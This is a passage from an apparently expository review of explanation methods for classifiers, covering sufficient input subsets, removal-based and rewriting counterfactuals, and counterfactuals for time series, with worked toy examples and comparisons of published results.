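One could also search forward, starting with nothing visible and repeatedly adding the word that raises the score most. But some words raise the score only when combined with others. Suppose "great" has been set aside and a forward search begins on "not", "bad" and "cast". Alone, "not" and "cast" each score -0.5 and "bad" scores -2.5. If the search picks "cast" first, it will then add "not" and "bad", and the set will contain an unnecessary word. A backward search starts with "not" and "bad" both visible, so hiding either one lowers the score, while hiding "cast" does not. Carter and colleagues prefer the backward direction for this reason, but they report no experiment that compares the two.

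BackSelect continues until every word is hidden, rather than stopping when the score first drops below the threshold, because the score can recover. In the four-word review, hiding "not" flips the label, and hiding "bad" as well flips it back. BackSelect avoids that drop by hiding "bad" first. With some inputs, though, it reaches a point where hiding any remaining word takes the score below the threshold, but hiding more words brings the score back up and leaves a smaller sufficient part.

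Carter and colleagues show this with an image of a handwritten 9 and a threshold of 0.7. As the search hid more pixels, the model's confidence fell below 0.7 and later rose above it again. Stopping when it first fell below 0.7 would have left a much larger set of pixels than the one the full search found, which scored 0.704.

### What the search guarantees

Carter and colleagues prove two propositions about the result. Proposition 1 states that hiding any one element of a set in the collection takes that set below the threshold *τ*. This is because FindSIS stops at the first set that reaches *τ*, so the set one element smaller scored below it. BackSelect chose that smaller set because it scored highest among all the sets made by removing one element, so the others must also score below *τ*.

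This makes every set minimal, but the second criterion is stricter, because hiding two elements can keep the score at or above the threshold even when hiding either one alone does not. This can happen with the rule from the previous section, which lowers the score by 4 when "not" stands directly before "great", if the investigator hides words by deleting them and sets the threshold at 1. BackSelect then hides "cast", "great", "bad" and "not", in that order. FindSIS reaches the threshold only with "not bad great", which scores 2.5. Deleting any one of these three words lowers the score to 0.5 or less, as Proposition 1 guarantees. Yet "great" alone scores 1.5, which is above the threshold. Since only "cast" is left, the search stops without reporting "great" as a set of its own.

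The prediction fails once the whole collection is hidden (Proposition 2), which follows from SIScollection's stopping rule. Carter and colleagues infer that the values responsible for the decision must lie within the collection. This is right in the sense that the model does not reach the decision without the collection. But the collection may be much larger than it needs to be for hiding it to change the prediction. In the four-word review, it contains "not", "bad" and "great", although hiding "not" alone would have flipped the label.

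For some simple models, SIS finds exactly the right sets. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, passed through an increasing function, all three criteria hold, and the first set consists of the features with the largest contributions. If the score is the highest of several scores, each computed from a separate group of features that is just enough by itself, SIS returns each group as a set. If it is the lowest of those scores, so every group is required, SIS returns a single set containing them all. Real networks mix these patterns. The toy model does too, since it adds up evidence but also treats "not bad" as a unit.

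SIS returns nothing for a default decision, so explaining both ends of a scale requires two thresholds with a neutral zone between them. For ratings between 0 and 1, Carter and colleagues count 0.85 or more as strongly positive and 0.45 or less as strongly negative. They reverse the sign of the score to run the search on low ratings. Neither decision is the default as long as the fully hidden text scores between the thresholds, which seqgra's documentation advises checking before using the method.

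### Beer reviews

The main test on text used reviews from BeerAdvocate, whose users rate a beer's aroma, appearance and palate separately. For each aspect, Carter and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that processes text word by word while keeping a memory of earlier words, to predict the rating. They then ran SIS on reviews held out from training. They also tested ways of masking a word, using 10,000 randomly chosen words. Replacing a word with the average embedding changed the predictions about as much as swapping in a random word did, with a mean change near zero. Zeroing the word's embedding, replacing the word with a padding token or deleting it changed the predictions more.

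For positive aroma predictions, the median set contained 3.9% of the review, and most reviews had only one or two sets. Typical examples were "smell amazing wonderful", "grapefruit mango pineapple" and "creme brulee brulee". A single word, such as "awful" or "vomit", could be enough to keep a negative aroma prediction.

The comparison included two established methods that give each word a weight. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input, and integrated gradients adds up the gradient of the score along a path from a neutral baseline to the real input. A third method hid each word by itself and ranked the words by how much the prediction changed.

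The comparison took two forms. In the first, each rival method kept only its top-ranked words, as many as in a typical SIS set for the same review. Predictions on these words alone were often far below 0.85. In the second, FindSIS added words in the rival method's order until the prediction reached 0.85. All the resulting parts were sufficient, so only their length differed. The table gives the median share of the review that each method needed, with the maximum in brackets.

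| Source of the word order | Aroma | Appearance | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackSelect | 3.9% (17.3%) | 2.6% (10.6%) | 2.4% (13.7%) |
| integrated gradients | 7.7% (89.7%) | 3.7% (89.3%) | 3.2% (56.1%) |
| LIME | 7.2% (84.0%) | 3.7% (98.2%) | 3.0% (57.0%) |
| hiding one word at a time | 5.1% (18.3%) | 3.0% (14.9%) | 2.8% (11.8%) |

As expected, SIS finds the shortest sufficient parts, since it is the only one of the four methods that searches for them. The setup also put the two established methods at a disadvantage. For integrated gradients, Carter's team summed absolute values over each word's embedding, which measures the size of a word's effect but ignores its direction. A word that counted strongly against the prediction could therefore be added early and make the part longer. LIME ranked words by deleting them, but the test of whether a part kept the prediction replaced missing words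 with an average. Hiding one word at a time used the same replacement as SIS and came much closer to its results, so some of SIS's apparent advantage over integrated gradients and LIME may come from these choices.

The gain over single removals is probably the best measure of what the step-by-step search adds. The gain in the medians was modest but consistent, except for the longest part for palate, where there was none.

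For 994 reviews, people had marked the sentences that described each aspect. When the LSTM was given only those sentences, its prediction often changed a good deal. One review's aroma score dropped by about 0.30 from 0.928, while another review's score of 0.900 remained almost unchanged. SIS sets overlapped more with the marked sentences when those sentences preserved the prediction, with a correlation of 0.49. This suggests that when SIS picked words outside the marked sentences, the LSTM was often using evidence that the human readers hadn't considered relevant.

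### DNA and its known motifs

Molecular biology offers a better benchmark than text, where nobody knows for certain which words the model ought to use. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and help switch genes on or off. Each one prefers certain short patterns of bases, called motifs, and the public database JASPAR lists many of them.

Carter and colleagues used 422 datasets, one for each experiment on a transcription factor. Each contained between 600 and 700,000 stretches of DNA, all 101 bases long, and half of them were bound by the factor. They trained a separate convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small pattern detectors along its input, on each dataset to predict binding. The threshold was the 90th percentile of the network's predictions on the test sequences, so SIS explained only the tenth of sequences with the highest predictions. To hide a base, they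 gave equal weight to all four letters, A, C, G and T, which is also how such models usually represent a base that the sequencing machine could not read. However, they had removed all sequences with unreadable bases from the data, so inputs with hidden bases were still off-distribution for these networks.

Most sequences had a single sufficient set. To compare it with the known motif, the researchers aligned the two and calculated their divergence,

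Div(*R*, *M*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *R<sub>i</sub>*(*j*) log(*R<sub>i</sub>*(*j*) / *M<sub>i</sub>*(*j*)),

where *M<sub>i</sub>*(*j*) is the motif's probability for base *j* at position *i*, and *R<sub>i</sub>*(*j*) is 1 for a base that the set shows and 1/4 for every base at a hidden position. Lower is better. A set does badly if it shows a base that is rare in the motif or leaves out a position where the motif is specific. Each extra base outside the motif adds log 4, or about 1.39, so the measure also rewards brevity.

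Across the 422 datasets, SIS sets were closer to the known motifs than the parts chosen by any rival method, with *p* at or below 0.00001 in every comparison. The search does not require the bases to be adjacent, yet for one factor examined in detail the sets formed two clusters of short sequences, each matching a different aspect of the motif. The match with known motifs is stronger evidence than the beer reviews provide, because the motifs come from outside the model. It rests on the plausible assumption that a network that predicts binding accurately must have learned the motif, which the test cannot check.

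### Does one model's evidence convince another?

Two models can be similarly accurate for different reasons. Carter and colleagues also trained a CNN on the aroma ratings, and its predictions correlated with the true ratings almost as well as the LSTM's (0.741 against 0.756). When they gave each model the other's SIS sets, the predictions typically failed to reach 0.85. The same happened with two classifiers of handwritten digits. They conclude that the models base their positive predictions on different evidence.

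The failures alone don't quite establish this. FindSIS stops as soon as a set reaches the threshold, so many sets pass only narrowly, and a slightly lower score from a second model would put them below it. The two models may also respond differently to an almost entirely blank text, even if they respond alike to complete reviews. A helpful control would be to retrain the LSTM from a different random starting point and test the original's sets on the copy. If the sets failed as often on the copy as on the CNN, the difference between an LSTM and a CNN could not explain the failures.

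The content of the sets is more persuasive. When the researchers grouped similar sets from both models, "delicious" (56 occurrences), "very nice" (23) and "wow" (20) came only from the CNN, while most sets in a cluster around "complex aroma" came from the LSTM. The CNN processed only three words at a time, and many of its sets were general praise that could equally describe a beer's taste, appearance or aroma. This gives an engineer a reason to prefer the LSTM that isn't apparent from the accuracy figures.

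### Alternatives that the search misses

SIS misses alternatives that share a word because the sets in a collection can't overlap. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) illustrates this with an invented model that rates only taste and needs to see both a taste word and an opinion. In "Tastes good, refreshing", either "tastes good" or "tastes refreshing" is sufficient. But once SIS has set aside "tastes" and "good", no taste word remains to go with "refreshing", so the search ends with one set. Carter's team accept this limitation because allowing overlaps could produce a huge number of sets, too many to compute or to read.

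SIS can also miss a separate alternative if contrary evidence masks it. Suppose "superb" adds 3 points to the toy model's score, and the review is "superb, bad, great cast". SIS finds "superb" first. The rest, "bad, great cast", scores -0.5, so the search stops, although "great" alone would score 1.5. The third criterion is still met because it applies only to the remainder as a whole.

Hiding words can also turn an irrelevant word into part of a sufficient set. In another of Camburu's examples, "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the model attaches each opinion to the nearest aspect, so only the first "amazing" affects the taste score. But if "smell" is hidden, the model attaches the second "amazing" to taste. "Tastes" and the second "amazing" then form a sufficient set, even though the second "amazing" didn't affect the taste score in the full review.

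SIS can make this mistake. When several words tie, seqgra's code hides the earliest first. In this review it would hide "the" and "smell", which doesn't weaken the prediction, and then the first "amazing", because the second can replace it. The search would end with "tastes" and the second "amazing", which is the wrong one, and it would find no other set once "tastes" was set aside.

Evidence that cancels out is also missing from minimal sets. Camburu imagines a model that adds up opinions on a beer with "an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste". Smell and taste cancel exactly, so "amazing appearance" is enough for the final score. That explanation doesn't show that the model used all three aspects.

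### Proofs instead of single runs

SIS replaces hidden features with a fixed value, so a set that passes its test could fail with a different value. Several recent methods look for sets that keep the prediction across a range of values for the hidden features. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls a set sufficient if the prediction stays the same for every value of the other features within a distance *ε* of the original input. Test runs alone cannot establish this for continuous features, so the method uses a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no such input changes the label.

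The search resembles a simpler BackSelect. It starts with all features fixed, tries releasing them one at a time, and leaves a feature free if the verifier shows that the remaining fixed features are sufficient. A single pass is enough. Fixing an extra feature only reduces the inputs to consider, so a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added. Therefore, if no single feature can be released from a sufficient set, no smaller set inside it is sufficient. SIS has no such guarantee, because adding a word can make a set fail its keep test, as when "great" passes and "bad, great" fails.

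The result still depends on the order of the releases, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) points out, and a different order might have led to a much smaller set. Finding the smallest set is harder. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that this problem is complete for Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>, a complexity class that computer scientists generally believe to be harder than NP. An algorithm has to find a set and also check that no combination of values for the remaining features changes the prediction. With a fixed replacement value, as in SIS, checking a candidate set takes only one run of the model.

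With simpler models, it is feasible to find the smallest set of features that keeps the prediction. A neural additive model computes a separate contribution from each feature and adds the contributions up. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes the smallest sufficient set from a sufficient set that may be larger but can't lose any of its features. For these models, an algorithm can find the smallest set with a number of verifier queries that grows only in proportion to the number of features. It is this fast only because the features don't interact, so it would not work on the toy model, where the effect of "bad" depends on "not". For text, it is also unclear what the proof covers, because a small region around a word's embedding may contain no other word.

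*Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025), which deals with event logs, uses a definition between the two extremes. A set of features is sufficient if the prediction stays the same with a high probability *δ* when the hidden features are drawn at random from a distribution consistent with the visible ones. This tests more than one replacement without requiring that all of them preserve the prediction. The problem from the previous section returns, because the investigator needs a good model of which events could plausibly have filled the gaps.

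## Which part must be removed or replaced to flip the prediction?

SIS searches for a small part of the input to keep, whereas Martens and Provost search for a minimal set of words whose removal flips the label. Removing a word means removing every occurrence of it. A document can have several minimal sets, and a user may want the smallest one, all of them, or as many as a program can find in a fixed time, which Martens and Provost treat as different search goals.

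### Following the largest drop in the score

Their method, SEDC, is a best-first search, which means that it always continues from the most promising set it has tested so far. For a document with a positive label, it works as follows:

1. Hide each word separately and record the score.
2. Report any word whose removal flips the label.
3. Among the sets that have not flipped the label, choose the one with the lowest score. Add each of the other words to it in turn and test the enlarged sets. Skip any set that contains an explanation already found, since it could not be minimal.
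4. Report the enlarged sets that flip the label, and return to step 3 until there are enough explanations or the search reaches a preset limit.

The four-word review "not bad, great cast" scores 2.5. The search first tries removing each word on its own, then continues from the removal of "great", the most promising one that did not flip the label.

| Round | Hidden | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
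| 1 | not | -0.5 | negative |
| 1 | bad | 1.5 | positive |
| 1 | great | 0.5 | positive |
| 1 | cast | 2.5 | positive |
| 2 | great, bad | -0.5 | negative |
| 2 | great, cast | 0.5 | positive |

The search finds "not" in the first round, and "bad" and "great" together in the second. It never tests "great" with "not", because "not" is already an explanation. If it continues, the only set left to test is "bad" with "cast", and removing that pair leaves the label positive. The search has then found every minimal explanation of this review with seven of the 15 possible removals.

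SEDC always finds a smallest explanation if the model is linear, because each word then adds a fixed amount to the score, whichever other words are visible. Removing the *k* words with the largest contributions therefore lowers the score more than removing any other *k* words. If that doesn't flip the label, removing any other *k* words won't either. The search removes the top word, then the top two, then the top three, until the label changes. Martens and Provost note that this determines how many words to list, which a plain list of important words leaves open. For example, the choice to list the ten words with the highest weights is arbitrary.

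With other models, words that duplicate each other can lead the search to an explanation that isn't minimal. Suppose a second toy model starts at -0.5, adds 2 points if "superb", "great" or both are visible, and adds 0.4 for "fun". The review "superb, great, fun cast" scores 1.9. Hiding "superb" or "great" alone changes nothing, because the other word still adds the 2 points. Hiding "fun" lowers the score to 1.5, so SEDC continues from there, and the first explanation it can reach is "fun", "superb" and "great". This set isn't minimal because hiding only "superb" and "great" gives -0.1, which is negative, but the search never tried that pair. An investigator could catch this mistake with a few extra model calls, by putting each word of the finished explanation back in turn and checking whether the label stays flipped.

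### Removing words in order of their weights

Ramon and colleagues instead used an established explanation method to assign a weight to every word, then removed words in order of weight until the label flipped. One version, LIME-C, uses weights from LIME. The other, SHAP-C, uses weights from SHAP, which approximates the Shapley values of game theory. A word's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over all the orders in which the words could be revealed.

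Like LIME, SHAP fits a linear formula to the model's outputs on altered copies of the input,

*g*(*x*′) = *φ*<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *φ<sub>j</sub>x*′<sub>*j*</sub>,

where *x*′<sub>*j*</sub> is 1 if word *j* is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and *φ<sub>j</sub>* is the word's weight. LIME hides words at random and gives more influence to copies that resemble the full text. For an input of *m* words, SHAP gives a copy with *s* visible words the influence

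(*m* − 1) / (C(*m*, *s*) · *s* · (*m* − *s*)),

where C(*m*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* words out of *m*. For the four-word review, a copy with one or three visible words gets 0.25 and a copy with two gets 0.125. Nearly empty and nearly complete texts therefore count most.

The second step is the same for both. The program sorts the words by weight and hides the top one, then the top two, and so on, until the label changes. It stops without an answer if it reaches a limit on size or time, or if it reaches words with negative weights, since these count against the label.

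For the four-word review, the exact Shapley values are 2 for "great", 1.5 for "not", 0 for "cast" and -0.5 for "bad". SHAP-C hides "great" first, which leaves a score of 0.5, then "not", which leaves "bad cast" at -2.5. Its explanation is therefore "great" and "not", although hiding "not" alone would have flipped the prediction. "Great" comes first because it adds 2 points in any context, while "not" adds 3 when "bad" is present and nothing otherwise. LIME-C may do better here because its samples give more influence to nearly complete texts, in which "bad" is usually visible, so "not" gets more credit.

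In the review "superb, great, fun cast", the weights help find a minimal explanation. Some samples hide "superb" and "great" together, and the resulting drop in the score gives both words a higher weight than "fun". Removing these two words then flips the label. SEDC enlarges a set by only one word at a time, so its first round tests only single words and cannot reveal that these two matter.

### Thirteen datasets

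Ramon and colleagues compared the three methods on 13 datasets. Three contained text: tweets about airlines, tweets sorted by topic, and posts to online discussion groups from the 20 Newsgroups collection, which Martens and Provost had also used to test their explanations. The other ten recorded behavior, such as the films people had watched or the Facebook pages they had liked, and in most of them the task was to predict a person's gender. None of the 13 datasets preserved the order of the elements. The average number of elements per input ranged from two to about 230 across the datasets.

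The researchers trained one linear and one nonlinear model on each dataset and explained the positive predictions, or a random sample of 300 when there were many. LIME and SHAP each used 5,000 altered copies per input. No explanation could have more than 30 elements or take more than five minutes. SEDC could enlarge at most 50 sets and stopped at its first explanation.

| Measure | SEDC | LIME-C | SHAP-C |
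|---|---|---|---|
| explained, linear models, average | 99.3% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| explained, nonlinear models, average | 88.7% | 92.7% | 90.6% |
| explained, Facebook, nonlinear | 70.3% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| median size, Facebook, nonlinear | 4.5 | 4 | 4.4 |
| median size, dating site, nonlinear | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| median time, 20 Newsgroups, linear | 0.19 s | 2.95 s | 3.36 s |
| median time, dating site, nonlinear | 0.84 s | 0.71 s | 1.18 s |

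With linear models, SEDC explained at least as many predictions as its rivals on every dataset. When the models were nonlinear, at least one rival always matched or beat it. Ramon and colleagues traced its failures to the limit of 50 sets. In some inputs, as in the "superb" and "great" example but with more elements, removing any single element left the score unchanged. SEDC then had to pick one at random and continue from there, and after a few such guesses it reached the limit.

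SHAP-C explained only 75% of the nonlinear model's positive predictions on the fraud data. In the other cases, all its weights were zero, so they gave no order for removing features. Increasing the number of altered copies from 5,000 to 7,000 raised the share explained to as much as 100%.

The explanations were short, with a median size between 1 and 4.5 elements for all three methods on every dataset. With linear models, the three methods had the same median on 12 of the 13 datasets. A method that removed elements at random, keeping only removals that lowered the score, needed a median of 30 elements for the linear model of the dating data, where the others needed 3. But the size comparison covers only inputs that all the methods could explain. This leaves out the hardest cases, so typical explanations may be somewhat longer than these medians.

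On the Facebook data, comparing averages gives a different result from comparing medians. SEDC's explanations had 8.34 elements on average, against 3.59 for LIME-C and 4.13 for SHAP-C, because a few of SEDC's were very long. Ramon and colleagues point out that SEDC might have found shorter ones if they had let it continue after its first explanation.

Each method's running time depends on how often it runs the model. To find a three-word explanation in a text of 200 words, SEDC needs about 600 runs if its search never has to backtrack. LIME-C and SHAP-C run the model 5,000 times to estimate the weights before they remove anything. SEDC is much faster when removing a few words is enough to flip the prediction, and its median time was under a second on every dataset. Its advantage shrinks as inputs and explanations grow, whereas the time for LIME-C hardly depends on the size of the explanation.

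Ramon and colleagues suggest, but did not test, running LIME first and then starting SEDC's search with the elements that LIME ranks highest. Their experiment does not show how the methods would compare on a model that processes words in order, where hiding a word can also change the meaning of its neighbors.

### When no removal is enough

In the Ramon study, all three methods explained exactly 28.67% of the nonlinear model's predictions on the Flickr data. The limits on size and steps can hardly account for the rest, because the average input had only three elements, few enough for SEDC to try every combination. The other predictions probably went unexplained because the model's default class was positive. Removal can fail completely only when the prediction is the default class, as with the toy sentiment model's negative label for "bad cast".

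A removal can also exist but be too large to be useful. For example, if a linear model starts at -0.5 and each of a review's 100 different words adds 0.05, the review scores 4.5 and the label doesn't flip until 90 words are gone. Listing those 90 words is a correct explanation, but a reader learns little from it except that the whole review was favorable. Something like this probably happened with the dating data, where SEDC left about 4% of the linear model's positive predictions unexplained within the limit of 30 elements, even though it finds a smallest removal for any linear model.

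With more than two classes, an investigator may want to know why the model chose one class rather than another specific class. Removing text gives little control over which class replaces the original prediction, because it weakens the evidence for the predicted class and the label goes to whichever class then scores highest. Removal can produce a particular class only if the text already contains evidence for it.

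### Rewriting the words instead

A method that can add or replace words does not have these limits. "Bad cast" becomes positive after inserting "not" before "bad", which gives a score of 0.5, or replacing "bad" with "great", which gives 1.5. But a text has far more possible rewordings than removals, and most rewordings are nonsense.

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, use a language model to suggest rewordings that read naturally. Their method, MiCE, leaves the classifier under study, called the predictor, unchanged. The language model, called the editor, is a version of T5, which can fill gaps in a text.

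In the first stage, MiCE trains the editor to fill gaps in a text with words typical of texts with a given label. It hides between 20% and 55% of the tokens in a training text, puts the text's label in front, and trains the editor to restore the hidden tokens. It hides the tokens with the largest gradients, where a small change would affect the predictor's score most.

The second stage rewrites the text to be explained:

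1. Choose a target class. In the experiments, this was the class that the predictor considered second most likely.
2. Hide the tokens with the largest gradients and put the name of the target class in front of the text.
3. Let the editor fill the gaps in 15 different ways and run the predictor on each version.
4. Repeat with different shares of hidden tokens, up to 55%, to find a small share that still flips the label to the target class.
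5. If no version succeeds, keep the three that come closest and edit them further, for up to three rounds.

Step 4 uses a binary search, which halves the range of possible shares each time instead of trying them all.

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on IMDB film reviews, newsgroup posts in six categories, and RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about short texts. The predictors were versions of RoBERTa with accuracies between 84% and 95.9%. The table gives the range over two ways of training the editor, one with the correct labels and one with the predictor's labels. Edit size is the number of words inserted, deleted or substituted, divided by the length of the original.

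| Task | Reached target class | Size of edit |
|---|---|---|
| film reviews | 100% | 17.3–18.5% |
| newsgroup posts | 99.2% | 26.1–27.1% |
| multiple-choice questions | 91.5–94.5% | 33.1–33.5% |

The edited texts were about as predictable to a separate language model as the originals, which suggests they remained fluent. Removing the labels from both stages increased the size of the edits to film reviews from 17.3% to 36.9% of the text, though the edits still nearly always flipped the prediction. Hiding random tokens during training, instead of those with large gradients, also made the edits larger on all three tasks.

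In one of the RACE questions, replacing text added evidence for a new answer, which removing text could not have done. The passage is a letter inviting a woman called Ann and her children to visit, and the question asks how they will travel. The predictor chose "by train", since the writer planned to meet them at the train station. To change the answer to "on foot", MiCE edited the passage so that the writer would meet Ann at her home on foot. Removing the train station might have weakened the first answer, but nothing in the original passage supported walking.

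In another question, the edit helped diagnose a mistake. Mark flies once in a friend's small plane and afterward thanks him for "those two trips", his first and his last. The predictor answered that Mark had flown twice. When MiCE changed "two trips" to "tricks", the answer changed to "only once", which was correct. Ross and colleagues suggest that a developer might then check whether the predictor has trouble with jokes and other figurative language.

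### What the new words cost

A flip is harder to interpret when the edit adds new words. If swapping "great" for "awful" changes the label, we can't tell whether removing "great" or adding "awful" caused the change.

Many IMDB film reviews end with a rating out of ten, and Ross and colleagues noticed that MiCE often changed it. In one example, an edit that included changing 7/10 to 4/10 made the prediction negative, although the rest of the text remained overwhelmingly favorable. To check whether this was a pattern, they took the 902 reviews whose predictions flipped after changes to no more than 5% of the words, and identified the words MiCE had removed or inserted unusually often. The removed words included "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" when MiCE made a prediction negative, and "4/10" when it made one positive.

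The pattern is good evidence that the predictor responds strongly to ratings, but it doesn't establish that the predictor had relied on the 7/10. The predictor might have called the review positive without any rating, and a 4/10 could still have flipped the prediction. Ross and colleagues write only that the predictor "may ignore the content" of a review that contains a score. Masking every rating in the 902 reviews and counting how many predictions flip would help to settle this. If few did, most of the original flips would be due to the new ratings rather than the removal of the old ones.

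The edits also depend on the editor. It learns from its training texts what negative reviews usually contain, so it is unlikely to propose a phrase that few reviewers use, even if that phrase would flip the prediction. For 76 film reviews, Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with changes that people had made to reverse the meaning. The edits were similar in size, 17.9% of the text for MiCE and 14.9% for the people, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the original words that the people had changed. This isn't a fault in itself, because the people's edits were meant to change the meaning of the review and MiCE's were meant to change the predicted label. But it does mean that a single edit shows one way to flip the label, and there may be many others.

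MiCE is also slow. Editing an average film review of about 230 tokens took 15 seconds, and each round after the first required generating 180 texts and running the predictor on each. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required prevents them from finding strictly minimal edits, where undoing any part of the edit would restore the original label. Some of the words MiCE changes may therefore have nothing to do with the flip.

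### Event logs

Removal suits some sequences, such as event logs, better than ordinary prose. An event log lists what a computer system or a business process did, one entry at a time. An anomaly detector labels the whole log as normal or anomalous, but the person who has to investigate needs to know which entries to look at. When the detector flags a log, CFDet searches for entries whose removal would make the rest look normal, and reports those entries as the anomalous ones.

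Removing the suspicious entries from a log usually flips the prediction to normal, since most detectors treat a log as normal unless something in it looks wrong. But the order of entries matters, and removing one can create a new anomaly. If a log contains "open file, write, close file", removing the first entry leaves a program that writes to a file it never opened. An anomaly can also be a missing entry, such as the approval for a payment. Removing the payment might make the log look normal, even though nothing was wrong with the payment except that its approval was missing.

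### Copying a window from another series

In a time series, the investigator has to replace the hidden readings with something, and the flat lines, averages and noise used in the earlier experiments all have faults. If the aim is to flip the prediction to a particular class, another real series can supply the new values. *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification* (Paredes Cetina, Benguessoum and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea with CONFETTI, a method for series with several channels, such as the three directions of movement that a motion sensor records.

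CONFETTI first searches a reference collection for the original's nearest neighbor among the series that the model assigns to another class with a probability of at least *θ*, a threshold that the user sets. If there is no such neighbor, the method stops without an explanation.

Next, CONFETTI looks for the part of the neighbor that matters most for its label. It uses a class activation map, which shows how much each time step contributed to a class's score. Such maps are available for networks that average the outputs of their internal pattern detectors over time just before the final layer, because that average can be split into the contributions of individual time steps. CONFETTI slides a window of two time steps along the map and chooses the position with the largest total contribution.

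CONFETTI then copies the neighbor's readings from this window into the original series, at the same time steps and in all channels. If the model now gives the target class a probability of at least *θ*, the result is the first counterfactual. If not, CONFETTI lengthens the window by one time step, looks for the best position again, and repeats the test on a fresh copy of the original.

The longer window doesn't have to contain the shorter one. Suppose the contributions of six time steps are 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7. The best window of length two covers steps 1 and 2, with a sum of 1.7. The best window of length three covers steps 4 to 6, with a sum of 2.0, so the edit moves to a different part of the series. In the worst case, the window grows until it covers the whole series and the counterfactual is the neighbor itself. Since the neighbor passed the threshold at the start, the search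 always succeeds once it has found a neighbor.

The first counterfactual usually changes more than necessary, because it replaces every channel in the window. In the final step, CONFETTI chooses, for each reading in the window, whether to keep the neighbor's value or restore the original. It uses an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with many random combinations, scores them, and produces new ones by recombining and altering the best. The algorithm simultaneously maximizes the target class's probability and minimizes both the number of changed readings and the distance from the original, accepting only combinations that reach *θ*. CONFETTI repeats this with shorter windows, then chooses the final counterfactual using a second setting, *α*, which sets how much weight to give confidence and a small number of changes.

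According to the paper's text, CONFETTI shortens the window one step at a time until it finds no further solution, but the pseudocode uses a binary search. The binary search is faster but can miss a short window that works. When a window of some length fails, it tries only longer ones, even though a shorter one in another position might have succeeded.

### Fewer changes, at a chosen level of confidence

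Paredes Cetina and colleagues tested CONFETTI on seven public datasets, mostly recordings of movement, with two types of convolutional network. The series had 30 to 207 time steps and 2 to 24 channels. They compared CONFETTI with three other methods. CoMTE replaces whole channels with those of a neighbor from another class. SETS exchanges shapelets, which are short patterns typical of a class. TSEvo uses an evolutionary algorithm without guidance about which time steps matter.

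The table shows averages for one of the two networks. Confidence here means one minus the probability the model still gives to the original class. Both versions of CONFETTI give equal weight to confidence and to making few changes.

| Method | Flipped | Readings left unchanged | Confidence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMTE | 93% | 54% | 0.86 | 341 s |
| SETS | 77% | 2% | 0.76 | 84 s |
| TSEvo | 80% | 1% | 0.80 | 8,625 s |
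| CONFETTI, *θ* = 0.51 | 100% | 85% | 0.69 | 200 s |
| CONFETTI, *θ* = 0.95 | 100% | 81% | 0.97 | 224 s |

CONFETTI changes far fewer readings than the other methods and always flips the label, which its design guarantees once it has a neighbor. The paper also claims that the model's confidence is higher for its counterfactuals than for those of other methods, but this holds only at the stricter threshold. At 0.51, confidence is lower than for CoMTE's counterfactuals, as one would expect from a search that accepts the first window to pass. The stricter threshold reduces the share of unchanged readings by only 4 percentage points, so there seems to be little reason to use 0.51 on these datasets.

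The map is less important than the method's design suggests. Paredes Cetina and colleagues ran CONFETTI without it, starting the evolutionary search from a window half as long as the series. The counterfactuals were significantly further from the originals and took longer to compute, but the number of changed readings did not differ significantly. The method can therefore be used with models that have no such map, though it works less well.

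CONFETTI chooses the window by its importance in the neighbor and does not check whether the same stretch of the original series mattered for the original label. A flip therefore shows only that the neighbor's readings in that window, placed in the original series, are enough for the target class. In effect, this is a keep test for a piece of the neighbor, with the original series as the replacement value for everything else.

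Copying can also produce an off-distribution input, even though every reading is real. The series may jump at the edges of the window, and after the last step the readings inside it may alternate between two different recordings. A useful control would be to copy the same window from another series of the *original* class. If the label also flipped in that case, the joins between recordings would be a more likely cause than the content of the window.

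### Six kinds of methods for time series

Schlegel and Seidl sort the methods for time series into six families and rate each on five criteria. Optimization-based methods adjust the readings directly, usually by following the model's gradient until the label changes. Evolutionary methods generate many candidates and select the best. Instance-based methods borrow values from a real series of another class, as in the first step of CONFETTI. Latent-space methods compress the series into a short list of numbers, change those, and convert the result back into a series. Segment-based methods change only contiguous stretches, and hybrid methods combine these approaches.

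| Family | Flips the label | Coherence over time | Few changes | Realism | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| optimization-based | high | low to medium | low | low to medium | low |
| evolutionary | high | high | high | medium to high | high |
| instance-based | medium to high | high | medium to high | high | medium |
| latent-space | high | high | medium | high | medium to high |
| segment-based | medium to high | very high | high | high | medium |
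| hybrid | high | high | high | high | medium to high |

On FordA, a dataset of automotive sensor readings, a gradient-based method can flip the label by shifting nearly every reading slightly downward. An instance-based method might replace a single oscillation around time step 100 and leave the rest of the series unchanged. An evolutionary method may offer several alternatives, such as one change at that same place and another in a valley around step 250. The gradient-based counterfactual may well be numerically closest to the original, but an engineer trying to locate a fault will learn more from the others. In Schlegel and Seidl's trials, evolutionary methods changed as little as 10% of a series, while unrestricted optimization sometimes changed more than 70%.

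The ratings in the table summarize the literature and Schlegel and Seidl's judgment, not a single measured comparison, and they fit poorly with the results of Paredes Cetina and colleagues. Schlegel and Seidl rate evolutionary methods, which include TSEvo, and segment-based methods, which include SETS, high for making few changes, but TSEvo and SETS left only 1% and 2% of the readings unchanged. CoMTE, from the family with the lowest rating, left more than half unchanged. Schlegel and Seidl also note that many methods report success rates near 100%, but SETS and TSEvo flipped the label in only about four out of five cases.

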